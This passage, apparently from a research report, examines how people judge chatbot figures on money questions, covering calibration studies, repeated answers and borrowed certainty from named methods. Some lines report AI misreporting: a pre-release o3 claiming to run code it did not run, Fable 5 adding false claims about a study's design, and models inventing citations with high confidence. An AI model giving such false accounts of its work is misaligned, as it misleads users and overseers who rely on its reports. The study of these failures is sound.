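An AI label made no significant difference to either measure. The community label raised intended reliance nearly as much as the expert label did, so part of the effect may come from naming any human source. The effect of the style did not measurably depend on the label.

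Participants also ranked all three versions of the advice for another scenario. The expert style came first for 47%, the community style for 29% and the AI style for 24%. Among those who saw no labels, 48% still put the expert style first. Only 7% of participants cited the source as a reason for their ranking, while 66% cited clear reasoning.

These effects are modest, and people may have had good reasons to prefer the expert versions, which explained trade-offs and longer-term consequences. Such explanations can make advice more useful. But a model can write in this style on request, whether or not its figures come from an expert or a program. Kapadia and colleagues kept the recommendation sound in every version, so their experiment can't show whether a professional style would have hidden an error. It also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do with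 their own money.

### A savings question with one right answer

Niszczota and Abbas (2023), in *GPT has become financially literate*, came closer to testing how people treat a calculated figure. They asked 184 Americans how much Mary should save each month to have $33,333 in four years, with an account paying 4.5% a year. Dividing the annual rate by 12 gives a monthly rate of 0.375%, so the deposit *D* must satisfy

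*D* × [1.00375⁴⁸ − 1] / 0.00375 = 33,333

The correct answer is $635.11. Participants first gave their own answer. The researchers then told them that GPT had answered the question 20 times, with an average of $637.50, and asked for a final answer. The participants with the most accurate final answers received a small bonus.

The study measured how far people moved towards GPT's answer, using the "weight of advice":

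*W* = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who moved from $700 to $660 when the advice was $637.50 would score 40/62.5 = 0.64. The average was 0.65, compared with 0.39 in an analysis of earlier studies of advice. People who thought they knew less about finance relied on GPT more (0.74) than those who thought they knew more (0.59).

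This was mostly a good decision, since the median error fell from 85% before the advice to about 2% after it. GPT's figure for the deposit was $2.39 too high, so Mary would exceed her target by about $125.

The researchers did not ask participants how they thought GPT had reached the figure. The model was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that produced its answers as text. Its small error suggests that it did not complete an exact calculation, but we can't tell from the figure alone whether it rounded along the way or estimated. The version of ChatGPT available then did worse on the same problem. Its 20 answers averaged $571.27, which would have left Mary about $3,350 short. Participants would probably have followed that figure too, since it looks just as exact, but Niszczota and Abbas did not test this.

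### Why matching answers can all be wrong

The $637.50 was an average of 20 attempts, all of them identical. The researchers had set the model's "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, to zero. At that setting the software picks the most likely token every time, so the other 19 attempts added almost no information about whether the first was right.

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) describes a study in which nineteen participants, nearly all graduate students, saw GPT-4's answers to a single question, sometimes one at a time and sometimes ten together. Some treated getting the same answer repeatedly as proof that it was correct. One participant, whose ten answers agreed, said they would not "even check Google" if the main answer always stayed the same. Another thought the agreement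 pointed to a reliable source or database.

The participants' questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly between one answer and ten, so the interviews show only that some people reason this way. The problem appeared even when the question wasn't about money. One puzzle was to work out which of three people from different families has an elder brother. Keira is an eldest child and has a brother, Clarissa is a youngest child and has a brother, and Olive is a youngest child and has a sister.

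The correct answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten answers printed in the paper gave Keira first, although two of those ended with Clarissa, so the most common opening answer was wrong. Swoopes and colleagues warn against using consistency alone as a measure of accuracy.

A simple model shows why repetition can't establish the truth. Suppose the answer on attempt *i* is

*xᵢ* = truth + *b* + *eᵢ*

where *b* is an error that the model makes every time and *eᵢ* is random variation. Averaging many attempts shrinks the random part but leaves *b* unchanged. ChatGPT's answers to Mary's question had a standard deviation of $139. The average of 20 such answers would typically vary by about 139/√20 = $31, but it was $64 too low. Most of the shortfall was therefore probably *b*, and another thousand attempts would probably still have given too small a deposit.

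Likewise, in the retirement question, a model that assumes a 7% return every time will report $1,281,473 every time, even if the savings go on to earn 3%. If three new conversations all return exactly that figure, that is fairly good evidence that the model repeated the same calculation, because independent guesses would rarely agree to the dollar. But the match doesn't show that 7% was a sensible assumption.

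Disagreement is more informative, because if two replies to Mary's question differ by $100, at least one is wrong. But people don't always treat disagreement as a warning. One participant in the puzzle group saw conflicting answers and concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Another participant, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, thought the variety of answers showed that the model was knowledgeable.

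### What the page can reveal

A cue is evidence of a calculation only if it appears more often with calculated figures than with guesses. In terms of odds:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue if calculated) / P(cue if guessed)

As an invented example, suppose half of the figures in chatbots' replies are calculated and half are guessed, and that 90% of the calculated figures and 60% of the guesses are stated to the dollar. A figure stated to the dollar would then have a 60% chance of being calculated, compared with 50% for all figures. If models started stating every guess to the dollar, that chance would fall to 47%, slightly below the 50% for all figures. None of the six studies measured the real percentages.

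Experiments support the judgements on length and fluency in this table. The others follow from how models produce text.

| Cue | Is it evidence of a calculation? | Can text alone imitate it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible code | Weak evidence, unless the app records that the code ran | Easily, including a made-up output |
| Restated inputs | Weak evidence | Easily, by copying the question |
| Decimal places | Very weak evidence | Easily |
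| Round numbers | Weak evidence of a guess | Yes, and a model can also avoid them |
| Length | Only if it includes working that someone can redo | Easily |
| Fluency | No | Yes, models write fluently either way |

A model can write a program and put an invented result underneath it without running anything, as a pre-release version of o3 did when it claimed to use a laptop. A panel in which the app itself displays the program and its output is much better evidence that the calculation was run, because software separate from the model creates that record. The reader still needs to check that the model's written answer describes the same calculation.

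Restated inputs are more useful for finding mistakes, such as a misread balance, than for confirming a calculation. A correct list doesn't prove that the model used those values, though changing one input and asking again may reveal that it didn't.

A language model generates decimal places the same way it generates the rest of its text, so they don't show that it did a calculation. ChatGPT-4o put a retired couple's income at $171,727.00, more than $228,000 below the right answer. An exact figure is still easier to test, because a guess is very unlikely to match a spreadsheet to the dollar.

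A single round number is also hard to interpret. The pattern in GPT-5.2's saving rates appeared only across answers for many people, and each user sees just one answer. If people avoided round numbers, they would encourage chatbots to add meaningless digits.

A longer reply may include working that a reader can redo, such as the monthly rate and the growth of the deposits, but the extra length may also come from general material about the benefits of saving early. Steyvers and colleagues found that extra explanation raised people's confidence without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so a reader has good reason to ignore length and look for steps to check. Fluent, professional wording is even less help in telling a calculation from a guess.

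### An experiment that would test it directly

Researchers could test whether people can tell a calculation from a guess by using questions that have one right answer, such as those about loan payments and savings targets. For each question, they would collect one reply from a model that ran a program and one from the same model without tools, which had to give a figure immediately. They would check the software's logs to confirm whether the model ran a program, because its own explanation might be false.

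The replies should include both right and wrong figures from each source. Otherwise, people who are good at noticing errors could seem to know which figures were guesses.

| Source | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executed calculation | Correct program and inputs | A program that ran with a misread balance |
| Guess | A guess within 1% of the answer | A guess more than 10% off |

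One group would see the original replies, and another would see versions edited to match in length, tone, number of decimal places and restated inputs. If people could identify the guesses only in the original replies, they must have relied on cues that the editing removed. The researchers could then add one cue at a time, such as a block of code or an extra paragraph, to see which ones change people's judgments.

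For each reply, participants would give the probability that each of two statements is true: a program calculated the figure, and the figure is right. To reward honest answers, the researchers could pay $1 × [1 − (*p* − *x*)²] for each probability, where *p* is the probability given and *x* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who believes a statement has a 70% chance of being true would expect to earn 79 cents by reporting 70%, but only 70 cents by reporting 100%.

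A separate task would give people a financial reason to check the figures. They would start each question with $1, lose it if they accepted a wrong figure, and could pay 30 cents for the correct answer. Half the figures would come from executed calculations and half would be guesses. Participants would know in advance that 5% of the executed figures and 50% of the guesses were wrong.

| Strategy | Average payment per question |
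| --- | --- |
| Check every figure | $0.70 |
| Never check | $0.725 |
| Check only the guesses, with perfect knowledge of which they are | $0.825 |

People who could tell a calculation from a guess would therefore earn more by checking guesses and accepting calculations. Unlike answers to a question about trust, people's choices would show whether they use the distinction when money depends on it.

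The experiment would need to be much larger than most of those above. Researchers would need about 780 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 55% accuracy from the 50% expected by chance. Judgements by the same person, or about the same reply, are not fully independent, so a reliable test would probably need several hundred people and dozens of questions.

A final group could see the app's own record of whether a program ran. The record would be useful if these participants checked more guesses and fewer correct calculations. But it might also lead them to stop checking calculations that used a misread balance, making those errors harder to catch.

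## Whether a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A chatbot could state its confidence in each figure it gives, such as "90% sure", to show readers which ones to check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 72% said that for financial planning it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident. But stated confidence helps only if it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and most tests suggest that the difference is small.

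### Scoring ten answers given at 90%

Suppose a chatbot answers ten money questions, states 90% confidence for each, and gets six right. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and what happened:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *xᵢ*)²

where *pᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Lower is better, and a chatbot that said 50% every time would score 0.25.

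*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups the answers into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*nₖ* / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where *nₖ* is the number of answers in bin *k*. All ten answers fall into one bin here, so the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30.

Neither score shows whether a model's stated confidence would help someone decide which answer to check. The table compares four chatbots that all get six of the ten questions right.

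| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | Errors found by checking the five least confident answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 2 on average |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 2 on average |
| 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 99% for the six right answers, 95% for the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.36 | 4 |

A chatbot that states 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but using its confidence to choose which answers to check works no better than choosing at random. The chatbot with the worst calibration scores is the one whose stated confidence is most useful for finding errors.

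Ranking answers by confidence helps only someone who can compare many answers. A saver who asks one question and sees "95%" has no reason to check the answer. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) argues that a system needs calibrated confidence to pass doubtful answers to a person while keeping errors under a set limit. A good ranking shows which answers to check first, but not how many to check to stay under that limit.

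Ten questions are also too few to measure the chatbot's accuracy precisely. If it had a 90% chance of being right each time, it would get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time, so there is good reason to suspect overconfidence. But its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of financial research tasks, measures calibration in bins of ten answers. If a model states 60% confidence and each answer in a bin really has a 60% chance of being right, chance alone would typically produce a gap of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points, between the stated confidence and the measured accuracy.

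### How to obtain a confidence figure

The model can write a percentage in its reply, but researchers have other methods, and most of them are invisible to a chatbot user.

| Method | How it works | What a chatbot user can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for a percentage | The model writes "90%" as text | The figure |
| Token probabilities | Software reads how likely the model found each token of its answer | Normally nothing, though some developer tools report them |
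| True/False check | The model gets its own answer back, and software reads the probability of "True" | Only the word "True" or "False", if the user asks |
| Repeated answers | Someone asks the same question several times and counts how many answers agree | All of it, by asking again in new conversations |
| Trained hedging | Training teaches the model when to write "possibly" or "very likely" | The words, but not whether they mean anything |
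| Internal probe | A small classifier reads the model's internal activity | Nothing, because it needs direct access to the model |

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compared several of these methods on about 6,100 questions about company filings, such as how much a reported figure had changed. Three small open models answered each question once. Wang then had each model repeat the question eight times for every wrong answer and a sample of the right ones. The approximate results are:

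| Model | Answers that all eight repeats matched | Wrong when all eight matched | Wrong otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 23% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 15% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 19% | 64% |

Agreement is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but a user who trusted every unanimous answer would still accept many errors. Token probabilities and the True/False check barely separated those errors from right answers. The better of the two had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. The internal probe reached 0.70 to 0.77, but a probe trained on one set of financial questions did much worse on another.

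In the largest group of unanimous errors, the model had the right numbers but used the wrong operation or made an arithmetic mistake. Wang didn't test any large models and turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, so current chatbots probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Repeated answers are also hard to interpret when a question has several good answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B became more accurate as the number of correct answers rose, while most measures of its confidence fell. Someone who asks five times what to do with a $5,000 bonus might be told "pay off the credit card" three times and "build an emergency fund" twice, and both answers could be sensible.

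### Training a model to hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, tried to make a model's expressed confidence match the consistency of its answers. They had the model answer each question ten times and measured how often the other answers contradicted each one. They then added hedges based on how people usually read such words, using "likely" for 55–70% agreement, "very likely" for 80–90%, and "certain" above 90%. Finally, they trained the model on these hedged answers.

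The main score is 1 when the hedges match the model's consistency and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. Training raised the score from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo2 13B, an open model, while accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the untrained model named Bruce Beresford without hedging. After training, it gave a different name but said it was unlikely to be right, which is more useful to a reader.

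The method matches a model's stated confidence to how consistently it gives an answer, but a consistent answer may still be wrong. A model that assumed a 7% return every time would learn to call the resulting $1,281,473 "certain".

Other training aims at correctness directly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that before training, a model's average confidence was 9 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. After training, the difference was between 16 and 36 points, depending on the set of questions. Training can therefore improve weak separation, but a user can't tell from the words "very likely" whether a chatbot has had such training.

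### What a stated percentage tracks

Without special training, a model's stated confidence is usually too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on general knowledge, logic, reading and other tasks. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have also found in people.

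One of their tests is close to retirement planning, which depends on how long the money has to last. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and minimum age at death, and asked it to guess the age at death and state the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They calculated the true chance from US Social Security life tables. For the one-year range, the models' stated chance averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Across all four ranges, reasoning models were almost exactly calibrated on average (53.5% stated, 54.2% actual), while the other models were overconfident (66.5% stated, 52.8% actual).

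Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what a stated confidence measures if it isn't the chance of being right. The study has two stages:

1. The model answers a question and rates its confidence, either from 0 to 100 or by choosing one of ten labels.
2. The model sees its answer again and chooses whether to give it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". It had no warning of this choice when it gave its rating.

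Kumaran then calculated how well the rating predicted the model's second-stage choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of eight models, four sets of questions, and different prompts and rating formats, the AUC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness.

For models without reasoning, stated confidence percentages separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. One of these models, Gemma 4 31B, gave 100% as its confidence for more than 98% of its answers to one set of questions.

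The 0.16 gap could arise even if the ratings measured only correctness. If a model's rating were a rough estimate of its chance of being right, and the model withheld any answer rated below 70, the rating would perfectly predict the choice to answer or withhold but only roughly predict correctness. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. With the ten labels, the remainder predicted the model's choice (a median AUC of 0.64) but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49).

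This argument depends on token probabilities being a good measure of the evidence for an answer. That is less true of reasoning models, where stated confidence identified right answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. Someone using a current reasoning chatbot may therefore have no better signal than the stated percentage. But "90% sure" seems to reflect how likely the model is to stick with its answer more than how often such answers are right.

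*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models expressed more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the user supplied them and up to 60% when the model did.

### Results on financial and legal questions

Good calibration on one subject may not carry over to another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that four models were all underconfident when recommending films and overconfident when recommending toys. Evidence from finance is therefore more useful here than evidence from trivia tests, but there is much less of it.

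*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the most detailed results on recent models. Six leading models acted as financial analysts and answered 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented filings, credit memos and meeting minutes. A harder version added irrelevant documents to the folder. The table splits the answers from the harder version at 90% confidence, for the models whose confidence Sánchez identified as varying least and most.

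| Model | Answers at 90 or above | Of these, wrong | Answers below 90 | Of these, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 118 | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 81 | 9 | 37 | 14 |

Someone who checked only the answers with a stated confidence below 90 would find 4 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26 errors. The same rule would find 14 of Fable 5's 23 errors, but would require checking far more answers. Fable 5 gave four more wrong answers without stating a confidence. Stated confidence can therefore be somewhat useful for finding one model's errors and nearly useless for finding another's.

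The exact error rates are less certain because the original marking software rejected some right answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers carried a confidence of 80 or more, but a revised marking scheme cut this to about 50%. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that, in trivia tests too, a right answer wrongly marked as an error looks exactly like overconfidence.

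Sánchez also reports that when Fable 5 was helping to draft the paper, its replies contained accurate tables from the result files alongside three false claims about the study's design. One was that the study had no test of questions that need many linked look-ups, when it did. The false claims had the same tone as the measured figures, and Sánchez noticed them only because the model's account was inconsistent. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to doubt that tone indicates reliability, even in Fable 5, the model whose stated confidence had been more informative.

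Published calibration tests on personal tax questions are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 rated its confidence at 9.4 out of 10 on average. It gave a wrong answer with a rating of at least 9 in 6.7% of all cases, and Meta AI did so in 31.7%. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), which covers questions on Saudi and European data protection law, the models' invented citations had an average confidence of 0.91. A cut-off strict enough to exclude them would also have rejected most correct answers. An invented tax threshold might well come with the same high confidence.

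When a model makes a forecast, the right answer doesn't exist yet. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. But reasoning models did well on life expectancy, so reasoning does not seem to help or harm calibration in general. Life tables are widely published, which may explain that result.

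### How people respond to confidence marks

Even accurate statements of confidence would help only if people used them. In their main experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer, either right or wrong, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a drug. Some people also saw a confidence percentage (85% or 30%), others a label or speech bubble stating high or low confidence, and others source icons, alone or with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". A control group saw only the answer.

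Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. None of the displays changed trust significantly compared with no mark at all. The level of confidence had a small effect on how accurate people thought the answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Comparison | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| High-confidence mark | 3.77 |
| Low-confidence mark | 3.62 |
| Right answer | 3.77 |
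| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

The confidence mark affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and a high-confidence mark raised the ratings of right and wrong answers alike. The marks could not have helped people spot errors overall, because the researchers put high and low marks on both kinds of answer. If every right answer had had a high mark and every wrong answer a low one, the two effects together would have made their ratings differ by only about 0.3 points. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the differences between displays disappeared.

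The experiment, run in June 2025, included no financial questions, and people might pay more attention to a low mark when their own savings are at stake. But the researchers' eight interviews suggest that people also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

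### Separate statements for arithmetic, rules and forecasts

A single percentage is even harder to interpret for a retirement projection, because the projection combines very different kinds of claims. Suppose the 45-year-old's savings are in a traditional 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, and the chatbot says it is "90% sure" they will have $936,464 at 65, with income tax due on withdrawals.

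In an invented example, the arithmetic has a 99% chance of being right, the tax rule a 90% chance, and a return of at least 5% a 50% chance. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.50, or about 45%. The chatbot could correctly report 99%, 90%, 50% or 45%, depending on which claim the figure describes. A saver who sees only "45%" can't tell that the arithmetic is very likely right and not worth redoing.

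An answer with a separate statement for each part could read:

> If you start with $200,000, add $1,000 at the end of each month for 20 years, and earn 5% a year after inflation, you will have $936,464 in today's money. A program calculated this, and you can open it below. Nobody knows what your savings will earn. At 3% a year you would have about $688,000, and at 7% about $1.28 million, but there is no reliable percentage for how likely each of these is. You will owe income tax on withdrawals if this is a traditional 401(k), but the rule is different for a Roth account. In tests on similar tax rules, 90% of answers were right, so this one is worth checking on the tax authority's website.

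The saver can check each part in a different way, by rerunning the program, looking up the rule, and deciding whether the plan would still work with a 3% return. The tax statement doesn't change the calculation, but it matters because if tax takes 15% of withdrawals, $936,464 pays for only as much as $796,000 of tax-free savings.

Splitting the answer into parts won't help much if the model just writes a percentage beside each one. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, models gave a separate confidence for each claim in short biographies, averaging 92% for supported claims and 83% for false ones, although only five claims were false. The sample reply instead bases its statements on a record that the program ran, a test of past answers about tax rules, and a range of returns. The 90% would have to come from a real test of that model on that kind of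 rule, and users don't currently get such tests.

### What would settle the dispute

Some models' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and some training widens the difference. But GPT-5.6 Sol gave 22 wrong answers with a stated confidence of 90% or above. A large test on ordinary money questions could show whether good separation or confident error is more typical.

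A study of whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones would need several hundred questions about arithmetic and current rules, worded the way people ask them and put to the products people use. Independent experts should agree on the answers and acceptable formats before any model replies. Estimating the accuracy of answers given with 90% stated confidence to within 3 percentage points would take about 385 such answers from each model. The researchers should report arithmetic and rules separately, since a model could be well calibrated on one but not the other.

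The most useful result would be the share of errors found by checking the least confident fifth of the answers. Checking a random fifth would find about a fifth of the errors. In Wang's test, checking the least confident fifth found 37% of Qwen's errors when the True/False check ranked the answers and 45% when the internal probe did. If checking the answers with the lowest stated percentages found half or more of the errors across several products, it would make sense to show those percentages to users. If it found little more than a fifth, the percentages would mostly give false reassurance. Researchers would also need to show the percentages to people who could lose money by accepting a wrong answer, because even an informative percentage doesn't help someone who thinks it means the answer has already been checked.

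Forecasts of long-run investment returns would remain untested. Researchers can test long-range forecasts only where the true odds are already known, as they are for life expectancy, and good results there would not show that a model can estimate the probabilities of stock market returns.

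## What naming a method such as Monte Carlo simulation does to an answer

A chatbot can make a figure look reliable by naming a method, even if it doesn't say how confident it is in the figure. Suppose someone with $500,000 asks whether it will grow to $1 million in 20 years, and the chatbot replies, "A Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 market scenarios gives you a 72% chance." Physicists, engineers and banks use Monte Carlo simulation, so a reader who has heard of it will probably take the 72% more seriously than "you have a decent chance". That may be reasonable, but the method is trusted because people have run it properly on inputs they had reason to believe. The chatbot may not have run the simulation properly, or at all, and may have had no good reason to believe its inputs.

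*Borrowed certainty* is the confidence that a figure gains from the name of a method, beyond what its inputs and execution justify. A figure deserves the method's standing only if four conditions hold:

1. The chatbot actually carried out the method. A model can write "I ran a simulation" when no program ran.
2. The inputs came from the user or from evidence.
3. The method suits the question.
4. The reply includes how far off the result could be.

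### How a Monte Carlo simulation works

A Monte Carlo simulation estimates a probability by generating many random futures and counting how many turn out well. For the $500,000, it could go like this:

1. Choose a distribution for each year's return. Here the *log return* (the natural logarithm of one plus the ordinary return) follows a bell curve with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation, or volatility, of 12%.
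2. Draw a random log return for the first year and apply it. A draw of −7% turns $500,000 into 500,000 × *e*^(−0.07) = $466,197.
3. Do the same for the other 19 years, which completes one trial.
4. Run 1,000 trials.
5. Divide the number of trials that ended with at least $1 million by 1,000.

A short program is enough:

```
import math, random
hits = 0
for trial in range(1000):
    balance = 500000
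    for year in range(20):
        balance *= math.exp(random.gauss(0.05, 0.12))
    if balance >= 1000000:
        hits += 1
print(hits / 1000)
```

It prints something close to 0.72, and a slightly different number each time.

This example is simple enough to check by formula. Log returns add up from year to year, so if each year's return has mean *μ*, the 20-year total also follows a bell curve, with mean 20*μ* and standard deviation 0.12 × √20 = 0.537. The money doubles if the total is at least ln 2 = 0.693, and the chance of that is

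*P* = Φ[(20*μ* − 0.693) / 0.537]

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. There is no such simple formula once the saver adds money every month, as in the earlier retirement example, which is one reason planners use simulations at all.

| Mean log return | Chance of reaching $1 million | Where 95% of 1,000-trial runs would fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 43% | 40–46% |
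| 4% | 58% | 55–61% |
| 5% | 72% | 69–74% |
| 6% | 83% | 80–85% |

The last column shows the sampling error, which is about 3 percentage points either way. It comes from using a limited number of random trials, and a million trials would reduce it to about a tenth of a point. But if the chatbot guessed a mean return of 5% and the right mean was 4%, a million trials would give a precise 72% when the answer is 58%. The "10,000 market scenarios" in the chatbot's reply all repeat the same assumption about returns, so they are not the 10,000 pieces of evidence they sound like.

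The chance of success also depends on what "5%" means. If the chatbot took it from a source that gave the ordinary average yearly return, the matching mean log return is about 4.2%, because volatility lowers compound growth, and the chance of success is 60%. A chatbot that mentions only "a 5% return" could therefore correctly report either 60% or 72%.

### How well history can supply the return

Taking the mean from past returns only partly helps to meet the second condition, because even a long record gives an imprecise estimate. With 12% volatility, the average of 100 years of independent log returns has a standard error of 0.12/√100, or 1.2 percentage points. If a century of returns averaged 5%, the true mean could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.6% to 7.4%, and the chance of reaching $1 million could be from 38% to 93%. This assumes that the next 20 years will behave like the last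 100, which is uncertain.

A simulation can allow for uncertainty about the mean by drawing a new mean at the start of each trial. The result here only drops from 72% to about 70%, because the high and low means largely cancel out. So 70% may be a reasonable single figure for someone who trusts the historical record. But the reader can't tell from it whether the mean came from a century of data or from the model's guess. They would have more reason to hold savings in reserve if they knew how wide the plausible range was.

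The third condition can fail even with good inputs. If the returns are not adjusted for inflation, a projected $1 million in 20 years will buy only what about $610,000 buys today, assuming 2.5% inflation. Even a sound projection of that balance does not by itself show whether someone can afford to retire.

### How much to stake under the Kelly criterion

The Kelly criterion is even more sensitive to a guess. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956 as a way to choose how much of one's wealth to stake on a repeated bet so that it grows as fast as possible in the long run. At even odds, a person who stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. If the chance of winning is *p*, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per bet is

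*g* = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. A 55% chance of winning therefore means staking 10% of wealth, and a 50% chance means staking nothing.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of their savings to put into a speculative investment that will either double or become worthless. The chatbot guesses that the chance of winning is 55%, applies the formula, and answers "10%, according to the Kelly criterion". The formula is right and the arithmetic is simple, but the 10% depends entirely on the guessed 55%. The table shows what would happen to $10,000 over 100 such bets.

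| Guessed chance of winning | Stake each time | After 55 wins and 45 losses | After 50 wins and 50 losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 55% | 10% | $16,501 | $6,050 |
| 60% | 20% | $9,863 | $1,299 |

If the true chance is 55%, a person who guesses 60% gives up all the growth they could have had, and if it is 50%, they typically lose almost everything. Few people could know which they face, because telling a 55% chance from a 50% one with reasonable reliability takes a record of about 780 independent bets.

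The method also rarely fits the question. Kelly's result is about a long series of bets with known odds, while most people who ask about a speculative investment are making one decision, and shares don't pay out like even-money bets. More general versions of the formula can handle other payoffs, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

### What the 4% rule was an answer to

The 4% rule comes from a 1994 paper by William Bengen, a financial planner. He used historical returns on US shares and bonds to find how much a retiree could withdraw in the first year, then raise with inflation every year, without running out of money within 30 years, even in the worst period on record. The answer was about 4%. Retirement Researcher's *The 4% Rule And The Search For A Safe Withdrawal Rate* points out that "safe" here has a purely historical meaning. "Safety-first" planners, who put a secure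 income ahead of the chance of a higher one, don't use the term this way.

The rule is quite pessimistic about returns, as it should be if it has to survive the worst case. Someone who withdraws 4% at the start of each year, in constant dollars, needs a steady return of only 1.31% after inflation to make the money last 30 years. The same return supports a different withdrawal over other periods:

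| Years the money has to last | Yearly withdrawal at a steady 1.31% real return |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 5.6% |
| 30 | 4.0% |
| 40 | 3.2% |

A person who retires at 55 may need to withdraw less than 4%, and a 75-year-old can probably afford to withdraw more. But in the lifetime simulation, GPT-5.2 nearly always recommended withdrawing 4% or less, whatever the retiree's age.

The research behind the rule has also changed. Bengen raised his own figure to about 4.7% in 2025 after including more kinds of assets, while the research firm Morningstar, which uses expected future returns, put its starting rate at 3.9% late that year. For the saver who retires with $936,464, the first year's income would be $44,014 under Bengen's newer figure and $36,522 under Morningstar's, a difference of about $7,500. A chatbot that cites "the 4% rule" as settled leaves out this disagreement.

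Many people also misstate the rule itself. All seven chatbots in the University of Georgia study recommended withdrawing 4% of savings a year, a description that fits both Bengen's fixed income and 4% of whatever is left each year. If the market falls 20% after the first withdrawal of $37,459, a retiree following Bengen would still take $37,459 in today's money, but one taking 4% of the remaining balance would get $28,768. Unlike Bengen's plan, the second can never quite run out, although the income may become too small to live on.

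### Whether technical form makes people believe more

A method's name can make an answer seem more certain than it is, but this does little harm unless people pay attention to the name. The best-known evidence that technical form makes claims more believable comes from an experiment on academic writing. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a prison record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random, with an equation that came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and meant nothing in the abstract.

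| Field of degree | People | Average lead of the abstract with the equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
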